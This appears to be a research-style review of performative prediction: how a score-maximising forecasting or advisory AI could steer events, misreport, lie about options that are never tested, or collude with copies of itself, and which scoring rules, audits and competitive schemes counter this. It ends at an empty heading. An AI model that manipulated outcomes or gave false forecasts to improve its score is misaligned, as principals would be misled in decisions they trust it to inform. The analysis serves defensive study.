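Oesterheld and colleagues consider "oracle AI", a proposed type of system that makes forecasts but does not pursue goals in the world. They show that if such a system knew its influence and maximised a proper scoring rule, which looks like a natural objective for it, it would shape events and misreport them, even though its only action is to publish a number. This result does not establish whether training would produce a system that behaves this way.

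### Best-scoring forecasts are almost never fixed points

A forecaster at a fixed point can raise or lower her forecast by a small amount $d$. The resulting error loses her an amount proportional to $d^2$, while the shift in the outcome gains her an amount proportional to $d$. For a small enough $d$ the gain is larger, since halving $d$ halves the gain but quarters the loss. She will leave the fixed point unless her stake there is zero or the true probability does not respond to her forecast.

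Oesterheld and colleagues turn this reasoning into a theorem for any smooth, strictly proper scoring rule. They draw the function $f$ at random from a distribution that gives no single value or slope a positive probability. Then, with probability one, no forecast strictly between 0% and 100% is both accurate and best-scoring.

"Almost never" is relative to that random draw, which excludes events like rain, where $f$ is flat everywhere. The theorem also rules out only exact honesty and sets no minimum distance from the fixed point, so a forecaster who is wrong by a hundredth of a point would satisfy it.

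The departure can nevertheless be very large. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule and every probability between 0% and 100%, there is a world in which that probability is the only fixed point and the forecaster prefers to report something else. They start from a world in which the true chance always equals the forecast, so the forecaster would choose whichever forecast has the highest score, such as 100%. Weakening her influence slightly can make 70% the only fixed point while 100% still scores better. If $\alpha$ is 0.99 in the crowdfunding example, a forecast of 100% produces a true chance of 99.7% and a loss of 0.003, while the honest forecast of 70% has a loss of 0.21.

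In another of their constructions, the only accurate forecast is 80%. The true chance is 2.4% if the forecaster publishes zero, rises by 0.97 points for each point of forecast, and levels off at 80%. Under the Brier loss, her best forecast is zero. This makes the event very unlikely, when it would have been probable had she forecast 80%. The principal would learn little of this by checking her accuracy, because she is wrong by only 2.4 points. So a unique and desirable fixed point is not enough to make a score-maximising forecaster safe to consult.

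### How large the error can be

For a yes-or-no event, the bound that Oesterheld and colleagues prove on the error of a best-scoring forecast comes to

$$|p - f(p)| \;\le\; |f'(p)|\,\frac{|G'(p)|}{G''(p)}.$$

The error is at most the strength of the forecaster's influence times her stake, divided by the curvature of the scoring rule. Stronger influence and a larger stake increase the incentive to misreport, while greater curvature increases the score she loses by doing so. For the Brier loss, the bound is $\alpha\,|p-\tfrac12|$, where $\alpha$ is the strength of her influence, so the error is at most $\alpha/2$. If $\alpha$ is below one, the distance between the forecast and the fixed point is at most the bound divided by $1-\alpha$.

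For the website with $\alpha = 0.2$, these limits are 5.3 and 6.7 points, exactly the error and distance of its forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues checked the bounds by simulation, trying every position of the fixed point for each value of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. Up to $\alpha = 0.5$, the worst error they found equaled the bound. At $\alpha = 0.2$, a forecaster whose fixed point is 87.5% does best to publish 100%, and the true chance is then 90%. The largest error overall was 25 points, at $\alpha = 0.5$.

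Under the logarithmic score, the same bound is about $0.22\alpha$, less than half as large, because the penalty for false certainty has no upper limit. (Developers train language models to predict text by minimizing the negative of this score.) With $\alpha = 0.4$, the crowdfunding website would publish about 85% instead of 100%, and the true chance would be about 76%. The distortion is much smaller, but the forecast is still about nine points too high.

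### A repair for yes-or-no events

The bound suggests how to design a better rule. If the bowl's curvature is large compared with its slope everywhere, the error must be small. An exponential function has this property, because its slope grows at a rate proportional to the slope itself. With

$$G(p) = \frac{1}{K}e^{Kp},$$

the ratio of slope to curvature is $1/K$ at every forecast, so the error is at most $\alpha/K$. By choosing a large enough $K$, the principal can make the error as small as she likes, provided that she knows an upper limit on the forecaster's influence.

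If she wants an error of at most one percentage point when $\alpha$ is 0.4, she can guarantee it with $K = 40$. But the penalty for a given misreport is then proportional to $e^{40q}$, where $q$ is the true probability, so a forecaster who misreports by one point loses almost 500 million times as much at 75% as at 25%. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that no one could sensibly pay a human expert on this scale, with millions of dollars at stake for some probabilities and a few cents for others. An AI system trained on this score might learn to forecast well only where misreports are penalized heavily.

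They also prove that any rule with a similar guarantee must have some version of this defect. Across the middle of the scale, the penalty for a misreport of fixed size must vary by a factor that grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. For influence up to $\alpha = 1$, their formula gives a minimum factor between 25% and 75% of only about 7 when the permitted error is one point, but more than $10^{20}$ when it is a tenth of a point. The exponential rule's factor is more than $10^{21}$ in the one-point case, so these results leave open whether a rule with much less variation could also keep the error within one point.

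Even a perfectly chosen exponential rule would not remove the incentive to steer. Its $G$ increases over the whole range from 0% to 100%, so among several fixed points the forecaster prefers the one that makes the event most likely. In the bank-run example, she would publish a forecast very close to 90% and cause the run. The principal could use the mirror image of the rule, which favours the lowest fixed point, but would then have to know in advance which outcome she wants.

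### Three or more outcomes

No such repair exists for a forecast over three or more outcomes, such as the winner of a three-way election. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for any given strength of influence, every proper scoring rule permits errors of at least a certain size. When the influence is weak, the tightest limit on error that a rule can guarantee shrinks only in proportion to the influence.

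With three candidates, A, B and C, a rule that is exponential in A's probability heavily penalises misreporting that probability, but does not penalise misreporting how the rest is split between B and C. If the forecaster can help A by misstating that split, she can do so without penalty. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each candidate and adding up the three exponential scores does not solve the problem, because the sum is itself a proper scoring rule for the three-way forecast, so the theorem applies to it too.

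The theorem assumes the principal knows only a limit on how strongly people react. She could do better with a good model of how voters respond, and Oesterheld and colleagues suggest studying specific models of this kind.

A simulation of 1,000 random worlds measured how large the errors are outside worst cases. Each world had five possible outcomes, and their true probabilities were a linear function of the published ones, with randomly drawn coefficients. Forecasts were scored with a rule equivalent to the Brier loss. The results exclude 52 worlds in which the search for the best-scoring forecast took more than two minutes. In the remaining 948, the mean inaccuracy, measured as the straight-line distance between the five published probabilities and the five true ones, was 0.100. That corresponds to moving about seven percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. Inaccuracy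 was below 0.042 in a quarter of the worlds and above 0.138 in another quarter. The mean distance from the fixed point was larger, at 0.152.

The forecasters in these worlds had a lot of influence. The regression line that Oesterheld and colleagues report implies that, on average, a change in the forecast could move the true probabilities by up to 0.56 times as much. Errors tended to be larger when influence was stronger, but the correlation was only 0.31, and the location of the fixed point mattered more. I take the simulations as evidence that large errors don't require a specially constructed world. We can't infer from them how large real forecasters' errors would be, because the coefficients weren't chosen to resemble real events.

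### Fining the forecaster for misreporting

Professional forecasters can also be audited. For example, a court can demand a financial institution's documents if it misreports an important figure. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds such audits to the model. The forecaster pays a fine if an audit finds that she misreported, and an audit is more likely to detect a misreport the further her forecast is from the truth.

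Chan considers two ways people might respond to a forecast. Under "drift", the true probability moves towards the forecast, as in the crowdfunding example. Under "reversion", a confident forecast pushes the probability back towards 50%, for instance because a leading candidate's supporters stay at home. In both cases, honesty is not optimal under any strictly proper rule, however large the fine, unless the original probability is 0%, 50% or 100%. For very small misreports, the expected fine, like the scoring rule's own penalty, is negligible compared with the gain from moving the outcome.

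A large fine does keep the misreport small. For the Brier loss under drift, with a chance of being caught equal to the squared misreport and a fine of $c$, Chan's formula becomes

$$\hat p = p^* + \frac{\alpha\,(p^*-\tfrac12)}{1-2\alpha + c}.$$

With no fine, this reduces to the formula derived above. When $\alpha = 0.4$, a fine of 1, the worst possible Brier loss, lowers the website's forecast from 100% to 76.7%, and a fine of 10 lowers it to 70.8%.

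Chan also compared three standard proper rules numerically, the Brier, logarithmic and spherical scores, with fines included. Under drift, no single score kept the forecaster closest to honesty at every true probability. Under reversion, the logarithmic score did worst. A principal who does not know how people will react therefore cannot be sure which rule will distort the forecast least.

Chan proposes paying the forecaster a fixed salary, subject only to the audit, instead of rewarding accuracy. She then gains nothing from influencing the event and reports the truth, but she also has no reason to learn more about the event than the auditor can check. Chan adds that an inaccurate forecast may look as plausible as the truth, and that it is unclear how an audit could penalize an algorithmic system. Developers could subtract a penalty from an AI forecaster's reward, but to calculate it they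 would need to know the probability they built the system to estimate.

Another problem is that Chan's audit compares the forecast with the probability before publication. That probability is also the fixed point under drift, but not under reversion. If a candidate's chance is 70% and the forecaster says so, the chance falls to 66.8% under reversion in Chan's model. The auditor would still enforce the 70% forecast, even though it is wrong by the time anyone can use it.

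### Scoring only the error

Boeken and colleagues propose estimating the forecaster's error from the outcomes. The incentive to steer comes entirely from the unpredictability term in the expected Brier loss. If the principal could score only the error term, the forecaster would get the best possible score of zero at any fixed point and a worse score everywhere else. Boeken and colleagues prove this for the error term of every strictly proper rule, as long as an accurate forecast exists.

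The principal doesn't know the true probability, so she can't compute the error directly. But she can estimate it if the forecaster makes the same forecast $p$ for $n$ similar cases. Let $\bar y$ be the share of cases in which the event happened. The estimate is

$$\hat D = (\bar y - p)^2 - \frac{\bar y\,(1-\bar y)}{n-1}.$$

The second term corrects for random variation. Even if the forecast is exactly right, the share of successes usually differs from it slightly, and this variation adds $q(1-q)/n$ to the expected squared gap. The correction equals that amount on average, so the expected value of $\hat D$ is exactly $(q-p)^2$.

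Take the website with $\alpha = 0.4$ and 100 campaigns. If it publishes 70% for all of them and 70 succeed, its average Brier loss is 0.21. If it publishes 100% for all of them and 82 succeed, its average Brier loss is 0.18, so exaggeration wins. The estimated errors reverse the order:

$$\text{honest: } 0 - \frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{99} \approx -0.002, \qquad \text{exaggerated: } 0.18^2 - \frac{0.82 \times 0.18}{99} \approx 0.031.$$

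An estimate can be negative when the match is closer than chance would usually produce. Without the correction, the expected score would still contain one hundredth of the unpredictability term, which would leave a weak incentive to steer outcomes. Boeken and colleagues also simulated data sets of 2 to 46 cases and confirmed that the corrected estimate is right on average even in tiny samples. They give a similar estimator for continuous quantities, such as prices.

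With two cases, the corrected estimate simplifies to $(y_1-p)(y_2-p)$, the product of their errors. For larger samples, it is the average of this product over all pairs of separate cases. The random variation in the two outcomes cancels out on average, whereas the Brier loss squares the error of a single case, so it is never negative and always includes that case's random variation.

With a single outcome there is no pair to multiply, so the principal can't use the method for a one-off event such as a particular election or bank run. The cases also have to be independent. If a recession could make all 100 campaigns fail, their misses would tend to have the same sign. The shared uncertainty would then count as error, and the website could again improve its score by making the outcomes more predictable.

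The estimates are also noisy. Boeken and colleagues note that noise does not change the incentive, because a forecaster who cares about her average score still does best by being accurate. But noise makes misreports slower to detect and learn from. When the website publishes 76.7% and the true chance is 71.3%, the squared error is about 0.003, while the estimate from 100 campaigns typically varies by about 0.006 by chance.

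I think a more serious problem is that the principal stops rewarding skill at telling cases apart. Suppose the website has no influence, and half of the campaigns have a 90% chance of success and the other half 50%. If the website publishes 70% for every campaign, its forecasts are right on average and its expected estimated error is roughly zero. The same is true if it does the research and correctly publishes 90% and 50%. The Brier loss would have rewarded the research, because the expected loss falls from 0.21 to 0.17. The principal can restore some of this reward by estimating the error separately for groups of campaigns that she can distinguish herself, but she needs repeated outcomes within every group, and she still doesn't reward the forecaster for differences that only it can see.

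Finally, the method leaves the forecaster indifferent among fixed points. If many similar banks faced the run risk described earlier, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all have an expected error of zero. She would no longer gain by causing runs, but she would not gain by preventing them either, so any small outside interest could determine which forecast she gave.

Her indifference also depends on knowing how depositors will react. Suppose she is sure that forecasting a 90% chance of a run would make the true chance 90%, but thinks that forecasting 10% might make it either 5% or 15%. The expected squared difference between the forecast and the true chance is then zero for the 90% forecast and 0.0025 for the 10% forecast. She would do better to forecast the run because she understands the effects of that forecast better.

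## Advice: forecasts that decide which option is chosen

No single forecast could be accurate in the epidemic example, but the forecaster knew that the chance of an epidemic was 60% with schools open and 5% with schools closed. She could publish both figures as a conditional forecast, and the authority's decision would not make either of them wrong. Boeken and colleagues note that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does something similar when it forecasts temperatures separately for several air pollution scenarios.

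Somebody has to choose the action, usually on the basis of the forecasts, so an adviser who wants a good score can try to influence that choice. An ordinary proper scoring rule may therefore not reward honesty, even though the forecast no longer seems to affect the outcome of any given action.

### When a conditional forecast is well defined

The pair of epidemic forecasts works because the forecaster can affect the epidemic only through the authority's decision. If parents read the 60% figure and kept their children at home even though schools were open, the true chance with open schools would depend on what she published. She would again have to look for a fixed point, which may not exist.

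Boeken and colleagues state the condition in two parts. The forecast may affect the outcome only through the action, and no hidden factor may influence both the action and the outcome. (In the language of causal diagrams, the action "d-separates" the forecast from the outcome.) The parents violate the first part. The authority would violate the second if it also reacted to hospital reports that the forecaster had not seen. Schools would then tend to close in winters that were already bad, and the share of closed-school winters with epidemics would depend on how often the forecast, rather than the reports, had prompted the closure.

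If the diagram meets the condition, there is exactly one correct conditional forecast. Boeken and colleagues prove that if it does not, some pattern of reactions consistent with the diagram leaves no correct conditional forecast. When the condition holds and the authority takes each action in some winters, a model fitted to enough past winters learns 60% and 5% in a single round, and refitting it later does not change these figures.

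Boeken and colleagues concede that the condition may be hard to justify in practice. The principal can sometimes come closer to meeting it by describing the actions in more detail. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a diner who asks for forecasts about each nearby restaurant but not about each dish. A forecast that the diner will not enjoy a restaurant could lead them to order something cheap there, so it could affect the meal even after they have chosen where to eat. A more detailed list of actions leaves less room for such influence but can become very long.

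### The lie that nobody tests

Suppose the condition holds for the firm that asks an AI adviser which of two products to launch. Product A would have a 50% chance of hitting its sales target, and product B would have a 25% chance. The firm launches whichever product the adviser rates higher, then scores the adviser's forecast for that product with the Brier loss. Boeken and colleagues adapted these numbers from Othman and Sandholm's *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010), which used the logarithmic score.

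| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Product launched | True chance of success | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | A | 50% | 0.25 |
| 20% | 25% | B | 25% | 0.1875 |
| 50% | 51% | B | 25% | 0.255 |

The first row shows the honest report. If the adviser falsely rates A at 20%, the firm launches B instead, which cuts the adviser's expected loss by a quarter and halves the firm's chance of success. The adviser's forecast for B is accurate, and its false forecast for A is never tested because the firm doesn't launch A. The adviser could also get B launched by overstating B's chances, as in the last row, but the launch would then test the false forecast, and the adviser would not benefit from the lie.

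If the firm made many such decisions, its records would show that products given a 25% chance of success succeeded 25% of the time. An auditor who checked only those records would conclude that the adviser was perfectly calibrated.

The adviser has no reason to lie when the best option is the most predictable. If A had a 90% chance of success and B 60%, honest forecasts would get A launched and give the adviser a loss of 0.09, compared with 0.24 if B were launched. Honesty conflicts with minimizing loss when a worse option is easier to predict, and an option that is almost certain to fail is very easy to predict. If a product C with a 2% chance of success were added to the original pair, the adviser would do best to rate A and B at 1%, which would get C launched and give a loss of about 0.02.

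Hudson describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. If the hospital asks for a single forecast, the best-scoring answer is exactly 70%, because it is the closest to 90% that does not trigger the care. Asking for conditional forecasts, one with the care and one without, does not solve the problem. If both forecasts are honest, the hospital provides the care, and the expected Brier loss is 0.16. If the predictor falsely claims that the care would raise the risk above 90%, the hospital withholds it. Only the accurate forecast of 90% is then scored, for an expected loss of 0.09.

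Besides preferring predictable options, a forecaster may prefer the option that other forecasters have misjudged most. In 1999 Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which traders forecast the result of each option and the organiser pays them for improving on the previous forecast. The organiser voids trades on any option that is not chosen. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market forecast gives solar a 67% chance of a profit and wind a 40% chance. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 33%. If she says so, the company invests in wind, and she earns nothing because she did not improve the wind forecast. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, and she expects to be paid for correcting the solar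 forecast.

### Two impossibility results

Othman and Sandholm proved that the firm cannot solve its problem by switching to another standard scoring rule. If a principal always takes the option with the best forecast, no symmetric rule gives a single adviser enough reason to be honest. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so the principal does not have to say which ones are good.

Boeken and colleagues drop the assumption that the principal takes the option with the best forecast, and find that even the forecast for the chosen option can be false. Suppose an easy option succeeds 10% of the time and a hard one 50%, and the principal takes the easy option only if the adviser rates its chance of success at 20%, and otherwise the hard one. An honest adviser has an expected Brier loss of 0.25. Saying 20% adds 0.01 for the error, but the principal then takes the easy option, which lowers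 the total expected loss to 0.10.

Their theorem covers any rule that scores only the forecast for the chosen option, provided that a misreport about some easy option can score better than the truth about some hard one. The Brier loss and the other usual rules allow this. No such rule makes accurate forecasting optimal for every way the principal might react, even when the conditional forecasts are well defined and every option has some chance of being taken.

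The principal in the proof behaves very oddly, so the theorem is weaker than it may sound. It rules out a score that works regardless of how the principal chooses. A principal who commits to a suitable way of choosing, or who changes what the score depends on, may still get honest advice. (Estimating the adviser's error from repeated cases, as in the previous section, is one such change, but it would leave the firm's adviser indifferent between honesty and the lie about A.)

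### Choosing at random

The lie about A works because the firm never launches A after hearing it. Even if the firm launched the product with the lower forecast 10% of the time, but kept the ordinary Brier loss, lying would still have a lower expected loss than honesty (0.203 against 0.244).

Chen and colleagues show that the firm also has to reweight the score. If $\pi_a$ is the probability with which the firm launches product $a$, and $p_a$ is the forecast for that product, the adviser's loss should be

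$$\frac{(p_a - y)^2}{\pi_a}.$$

The firm tests a product with probability $\pi_a$ and divides the adviser's loss by $\pi_a$, so the probability cancels out of the expected loss. The adviser's expected loss is then the sum of its losses on both products, as if the firm had launched both. That sum is 0.4375 if the adviser reports honestly and 0.5275 if it lies about A, so the adviser no longer benefits from lying to get B launched.

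Chen and colleagues compare the firm to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect questions the assistant is unlikely to mark, unless those questions count for correspondingly more when they are marked.

Chen and colleagues also prove that a decision market can give strict incentives for honesty about every option only if every option has some chance of being taken. There are exceptions for a single adviser, but they are too rare to be of much use. The firm would therefore sometimes have to launch a product it believed to be worse, and a hospital would sometimes have to withhold treatment it expected to save lives. They acknowledge that a commitment to act this way may not be credible.

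Making the probability very small reduces this problem but makes the adviser's score depend heavily on a few decisions. If the firm launches the lower-rated product 1% of the time, its chance of success is 49.75%, close to the full 50%. But if it launches B after a forecast of 25% and B succeeds, the adviser's loss is 56, because the firm divides 0.5625 by 0.01. Most decisions would provide no evidence about the unpopular options. Hudson points out that an AI adviser would need more training data as the probability shrank, and that human decision-makers may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose.

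*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests scoring forecasts of an observable proxy for each option's consequences. The firm could show both products to a test panel, ask the adviser to forecast the panel's verdicts, and score both forecasts. It could then always launch the product with the better forecast. The usefulness of the advice would depend on how well the panel's verdicts predict later sales.

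### Paying the adviser for the result

A principal who is willing to say which outcomes are good can align the adviser's interests with her own. If the firm gives the adviser one point for a successful launch and nothing otherwise, the adviser expects 0.5 points from A and 0.25 from B, so it wants the firm to launch A. Boeken and colleagues call this a utility score. The adviser's score equals the principal's utility, a number that measures how much she values each outcome. The adviser has no reason to mislead the firm about which product is better, but it has little reason to get the probabilities right, because its score is the same whether it rates A at 50% or at 90%.

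Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020), in *Decision Scoring Rules*, ask how to get both a good recommendation and an honest forecast of what will follow from it. Chen and colleagues had already given a construction for this that uses the convex functions behind proper scoring rules. The Brier loss favours likely failures as much as likely successes, so the principal needs a convex function that rises all the way from certain failure to certain success. One example is $G(p) = p^2$, which gives the score

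$$y - (p-y)^2,$$

or one point for success minus the Brier loss. An honest adviser expects 0.25 from a launch of A and 0.0625 from a launch of B. It recommends A, and overstating A's chances would cost it the usual penalty for error.

With more than two possible outcomes, an accuracy bonus can distort the choice. Suppose one project pays 0 or 1 with equal probability, and another always pays 0.49. The first pays slightly more on average, but the second is trivial to forecast. If the adviser receives the project's payoff plus a bonus of up to 0.1 for accuracy, it may well prefer the second.

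Boeken and colleagues prove that the bonus is safe if its maximum is smaller than the gap in expected utility between any two options. Here the gap is 0.01. A bonus that small gives the adviser very little reason to forecast accurately. The principal also has to know a lower limit on the gap before she hears any forecasts. Boeken and colleagues suggest that she might know one for a high-risk, high-reward action such as a risky operation or a bold marketing campaign.

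The main drawback is having to state the utility. This is easy for a sales target but hard for a medical treatment that affects pain, independence and length of life. If the formula for utility leaves something out, the adviser will favour options that score well on the formula, even if they do badly on what it omits. Hudson adds that the outcome may change what the principal values, or her ability to report it. An adviser rewarded according to her later reports could then gain by recommending options that change those reports.

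### Making forecasters compete

Hudson proposes scoring two or more forecasters against each other. With two forecasters and the Brier loss, each one's score for the chosen option is its rival's loss minus its own. With more forecasters, each one's score is the average loss of the others minus its own. The scores always add up to zero.

If the true chance of success for the chosen option is $q$, the first forecaster's expected score is

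$$(p_2 - q)^2 - (p_1 - q)^2.$$

The unpredictability of the option adds $q(1-q)$ to both losses, so it cancels out when they are compared. A product's predictability therefore gives a forecaster no reason to steer the firm towards it. Estimating the error from repeated cases also removes this term, but competition requires only a single outcome.

Hudson's main theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. The principal considers only the most favourable forecast for each option and takes the option that looks best. An equilibrium is a set of reports in which no forecaster could expect a higher score by changing its own report alone. The theorem concludes that in every equilibrium, the principal takes the option she would prefer if she knew the truth, and all the forecasts for that option are honest.

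A forecaster that reports honestly about both products can never expect a negative score, since no rival can have a smaller expected error. Because the scores add up to zero, each forecaster must expect exactly zero in equilibrium, so lies that let either one expect more cannot be an equilibrium. Suppose both forecasters rate A at 20% to get B launched. Either could switch to the true 50%, which would get A launched and earn 0.09 at the other's expense. If instead one of them rates B at 60%, so that the firm launches B, the other could earn about 0.12 by stating the true 25%.

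Forecasts for options that the principal does not take may still be false, within some limit. If one forecaster rates B at 0%, its rival might try to get B launched to expose the error. But the rival would have to rate B above 50% to do so, and under the Brier loss its own error would be slightly larger than the one it exposed. Under the logarithmic score, calling a possible event impossible carries an infinite expected penalty, so the rival would gain by exposing the lie.

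A principal who wants honest forecasts for several options can randomise among only those she would be willing to take, whereas the scheme of Chen and colleagues would also require her to risk the terrible ones. For long lists, Hudson shows that repeated comparisons between halves of the list preserve the incentives, so about ten comparisons are enough for 1,000 options.

Hudson also proves that, among symmetric scoring rules, only those of this zero-sum form can achieve the result for every principal with consistent preferences. An ordinary accuracy score is therefore unlikely to produce honest advice. The principal still needs to know what she prefers when she compares the forecasts, but she does not have to write a formula in advance that assigns a value to every outcome.

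### The experiments

Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight options and eight outcomes. A randomly initialised neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated principal with random preferences tended to choose the options that looked best to it. Training accounted for each forecast's effect on the principal's choice, so a model trained only on its own accuracy would learn to exploit that effect.

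The model became more accurate than any other about the options that the principal took. But its accuracy across all eight options rose at first and then fell sharply, and at that point the principal's results stopped improving. In two zero-sum versions, both accuracy across all eight options and the principal's results kept improving. One version trained the model against an exact copy of itself. The other used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to get two different forecasts from the same model.

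In a second experiment, Hudson started with a model that had already learned to manipulate the choice. Training it against an exact copy reduced the manipulation about as much as training that ignored the forecasts' effect on the choice. Adding dropout reduced it faster and further. Hudson speculates that small differences between the forecasts give the more accurate model an incentive to get its option chosen.

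Training against an exact copy matched training that ignored influence because of how the zero-sum score works. A model can raise that score by forecasting the chosen option better or by changing which option the principal takes. Against an exact copy, the difference in losses is zero for every option, so changing the choice doesn't affect the score, and only the incentive to forecast better remains. Using a copy is in effect a way to train the model to ignore its influence, and the experiment shows that this works in a setting where training would otherwise have taught manipulation. The experiment is much weaker evidence about competition between systems that plan their reports.

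### Forecasters who know different things

Hudson says further theory should relax the assumption of equal information. A small change to the example shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose the first forecaster knows that the true chances are 50% for A and 25% for B, while the second sincerely believes they are 40% and 45%.

If both are honest, the firm launches A because the first forecaster gives it a 50% chance, and the first forecaster expects a score of 0.01. If the first forecaster instead rates A at 20%, the most favourable forecasts are 40% for A and 45% for B, so the firm launches B. The second forecaster's error is larger on B than on A, so the first forecaster's expected score rises to 0.04. The firm's chance of success falls from 50% to 25%, and once again nobody tests the false forecast, because the firm doesn't launch A.

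The trader in the energy market had this motive and wanted the company to invest where others were most mistaken. In this example, neither averaging the two forecasts nor following the advice of a randomly chosen forecaster would help. Over many decisions, the second forecaster might learn that it tends to be too optimistic about products like B. Hudson mentions studying how forecasters learn each other's information, but the theorem does not cover what happens while they are still learning.

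In Hudson's simulation, differences between the forecasts produced with dropout did not lead to dishonesty. But those differences came from random changes to one network, and neither forecast drew on lasting private information that could be exploited.

### Copies and collusion

Hudson notes that using two copies of one model largely solves the problem of unequal information. But it also weakens the argument for honesty, because the proof requires one forecaster to change its report while the other's stays the same. If a model reasons about its reports and expects its copy to reason identically, it will expect a score of zero whatever it says, so the score gives it no reason to be honest. Training that treats the copy's forecast as fixed avoids this, but only to the extent that the trained model does not reason this way when the firm uses it.

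Collusion is less of a threat when the forecasters care only about their scores. Their scores always sum to zero, so a group that includes every forecaster has no gain to divide. If one forecaster stays honest and knows as much as the rest, the others cannot expect a positive total. Collaboration can also help the principal. If she averages the forecasts of three or more forecasters, a single honest one may be unable to correct the others, and a bad choice can persist. In the earlier version of the paper, Hudson (2024) shows that this cannot happen in an equilibrium that also withstands changes by whole groups of forecasters.

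Making the scores sum to zero does not prevent lying if the forecasters share an interest in the decision itself. Suppose two copies both want the firm to launch B, and both falsely rate A at 20%. Each scores zero, as it would if both were honest. Boutilier considers a single expert with such an interest in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), and proposes compensating the expert for decisions that go against its wishes, which the principal would have to know. As Chen and colleagues point out, Boutilier's model also assumes that the decision does not affect the event being forecast, which is not true of a product launch.

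An honest third forecaster would be a better safeguard. If it rated A at 50%, A would be launched and it would earn 0.09, while the two copies would lose 0.045 each. But it would need to know about as much as the copies do without sharing their interest in B. A third copy of the same model would have the same information but probably also the same interest. Developers could make shared interests less likely by building the forecasters separately from different data, but then the forecasters would know different things, and the better-informed one could again gain by lying about A.

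## How much forecasts and advice change events in practice

How far a score-maximising forecaster departs from honesty depends on how strongly people react to its forecasts. The examples so far have assumed the strength of this reaction, such as 0.2 or 0.4 points of true probability for each point added to the crowdfunding forecast. Researchers have measured influence in only a few real settings, and rarely as the change in true probability per point of forecast.

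The evidence bears on three claims. The weakest is that a forecast or a piece of advice changes what people do. A stronger claim is that the change is large enough to matter for somebody's score, which depends on how the score is calculated as well as on how people respond. The strongest is that a system used its influence in order to score better. A system may be very influential without ever doing this, and influence may improve a system's score even if nothing in its training favoured that.

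### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a general measure of influence. They had digital platforms in mind, whose market power is hard to assess with the usual tools of competition law. Let $z(u)$ be the data that describe person $u$ now, and let $z_f(u)$ be the data that would describe the same person if the firm deployed model $f$ instead. The firm's performative power is

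$$P = \sup_{f}\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{U}|}\sum_{u \in \mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{dist}(z(u), z_f(u))\big].$$

In words, it is the largest average change the firm could cause in a population $\mathcal{U}$ by switching to any other available model. For a video platform, the data might be the minutes each viewer spends on radical content. The formula averages the size of each person's change, so an increase for one viewer does not cancel a decrease for another.

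An investigator can find a lower limit on a firm's performative power by measuring the effect of a single change, without knowing the firm's goals or how its market works. But a firm's performative power depends on which people, data and alternative models the investigator considers.

Hardt and colleagues also use the measure to bound the firm's loss. If the firm trains a model on data from any past deployment and ignores its own influence, its expected loss after deployment is at most $4L_zP$ higher than the lowest it could achieve by steering. Here $L_z$ is again the most that the loss can change when the data move by one unit. Each model produces data within $P$ of the present data, so the data from any two models differ by at most $2P$, and moving a model from one set of data to the other changes its loss by at most $2L_zP$. The comparison involves two such moves, one for the trained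 model and one for the steering model, which gives $4L_zP$. Unlike the bounds on retraining, this bound doesn't require the loss to be convex.

For a yes-or-no event and the Brier loss, $L_z$ is 1. If no available model could change the outcome for more than 1% of people, steering could lower the expected loss by at most 0.04. A large gain therefore requires high performative power, though high performative power does not guarantee any gain. With an influence of 0.2, the crowdfunding website could move the true chance furthest from 70% by publishing a forecast of zero, which would lower it to 56%. Its performative power is therefore 0.14, which limits its gain to 0.56, but exaggerating lowers its expected loss by only 0.003.

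Competition can reduce this power. Hardt and colleagues find that neither firm has any performative power at equilibrium in a simplified market where people go to whichever of two firms offers them better terms. They also find that when many firms share a population equally, the firms' models approach a performatively stable one as the number of firms grows. If the firms colluded, however, they would regain the power of a monopoly and choose a performatively optimal model. By the same reasoning, having many AI advisers would do little to prevent steering if they all ran the same model and acted together.

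### Reordering search results

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) reports the first experiment designed to measure performative power. The researchers wrote a browser extension that rearranged a page of search results before the user saw it. It picked an arrangement at random for each search and recorded the position of the result the user clicked. They recruited 85 people, personally or by email, who used the extension for their everyday searches between September 2023 and January 2024. The analysis covers 45,625 clicks, almost 99% of them on Google.

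In Google's own order, the first result had a click rate of 43%. When the extension swapped the first two results, the rate for the same page fell to 24%. Moving the page from first to third place lowered its rate by 27 percentage points. The researchers note that the European Commission had reported an effect of similar size in the United Kingdom for a move of two places.

Whichever page the extension put first got the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that all the rankings were close to performatively stable. If a search engine ranked pages by expected clicks, the clicks would confirm its ranking, even if someone had swapped the top two pages beforehand. Relevance still mattered, since Google's original first result got more clicks in first place than the second or third result did when moved there.

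To see whether an influence of this size could matter for a score, suppose somebody used the Brier loss to score a search engine on forecasting whether a user will click a particular page. Suppose too that the engine knew only the averages from the experiment. If it put the page first, the accurate forecast would be 43%, with an expected loss of 0.245. If it put the page second, the accurate forecast would be 24%, with a loss of 0.182. The engine could therefore cut its loss by a quarter by demoting the page that users most wanted. (A real engine would know more about each search, so its gain could be larger or smaller.)

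The participants were a small group the researchers trusted, and the extension changed individual searches without permanently altering the engine. If Google kept putting worse pages first, its users might learn to look further down the list or go elsewhere. The Commission had to stop an earlier experiment on Bing after one week because users were sensitive to the drop in quality. The measured effects are therefore better evidence of what a search engine could do with a small change than of how far it could push its users over several years.

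### When a prognosis decides the treatment

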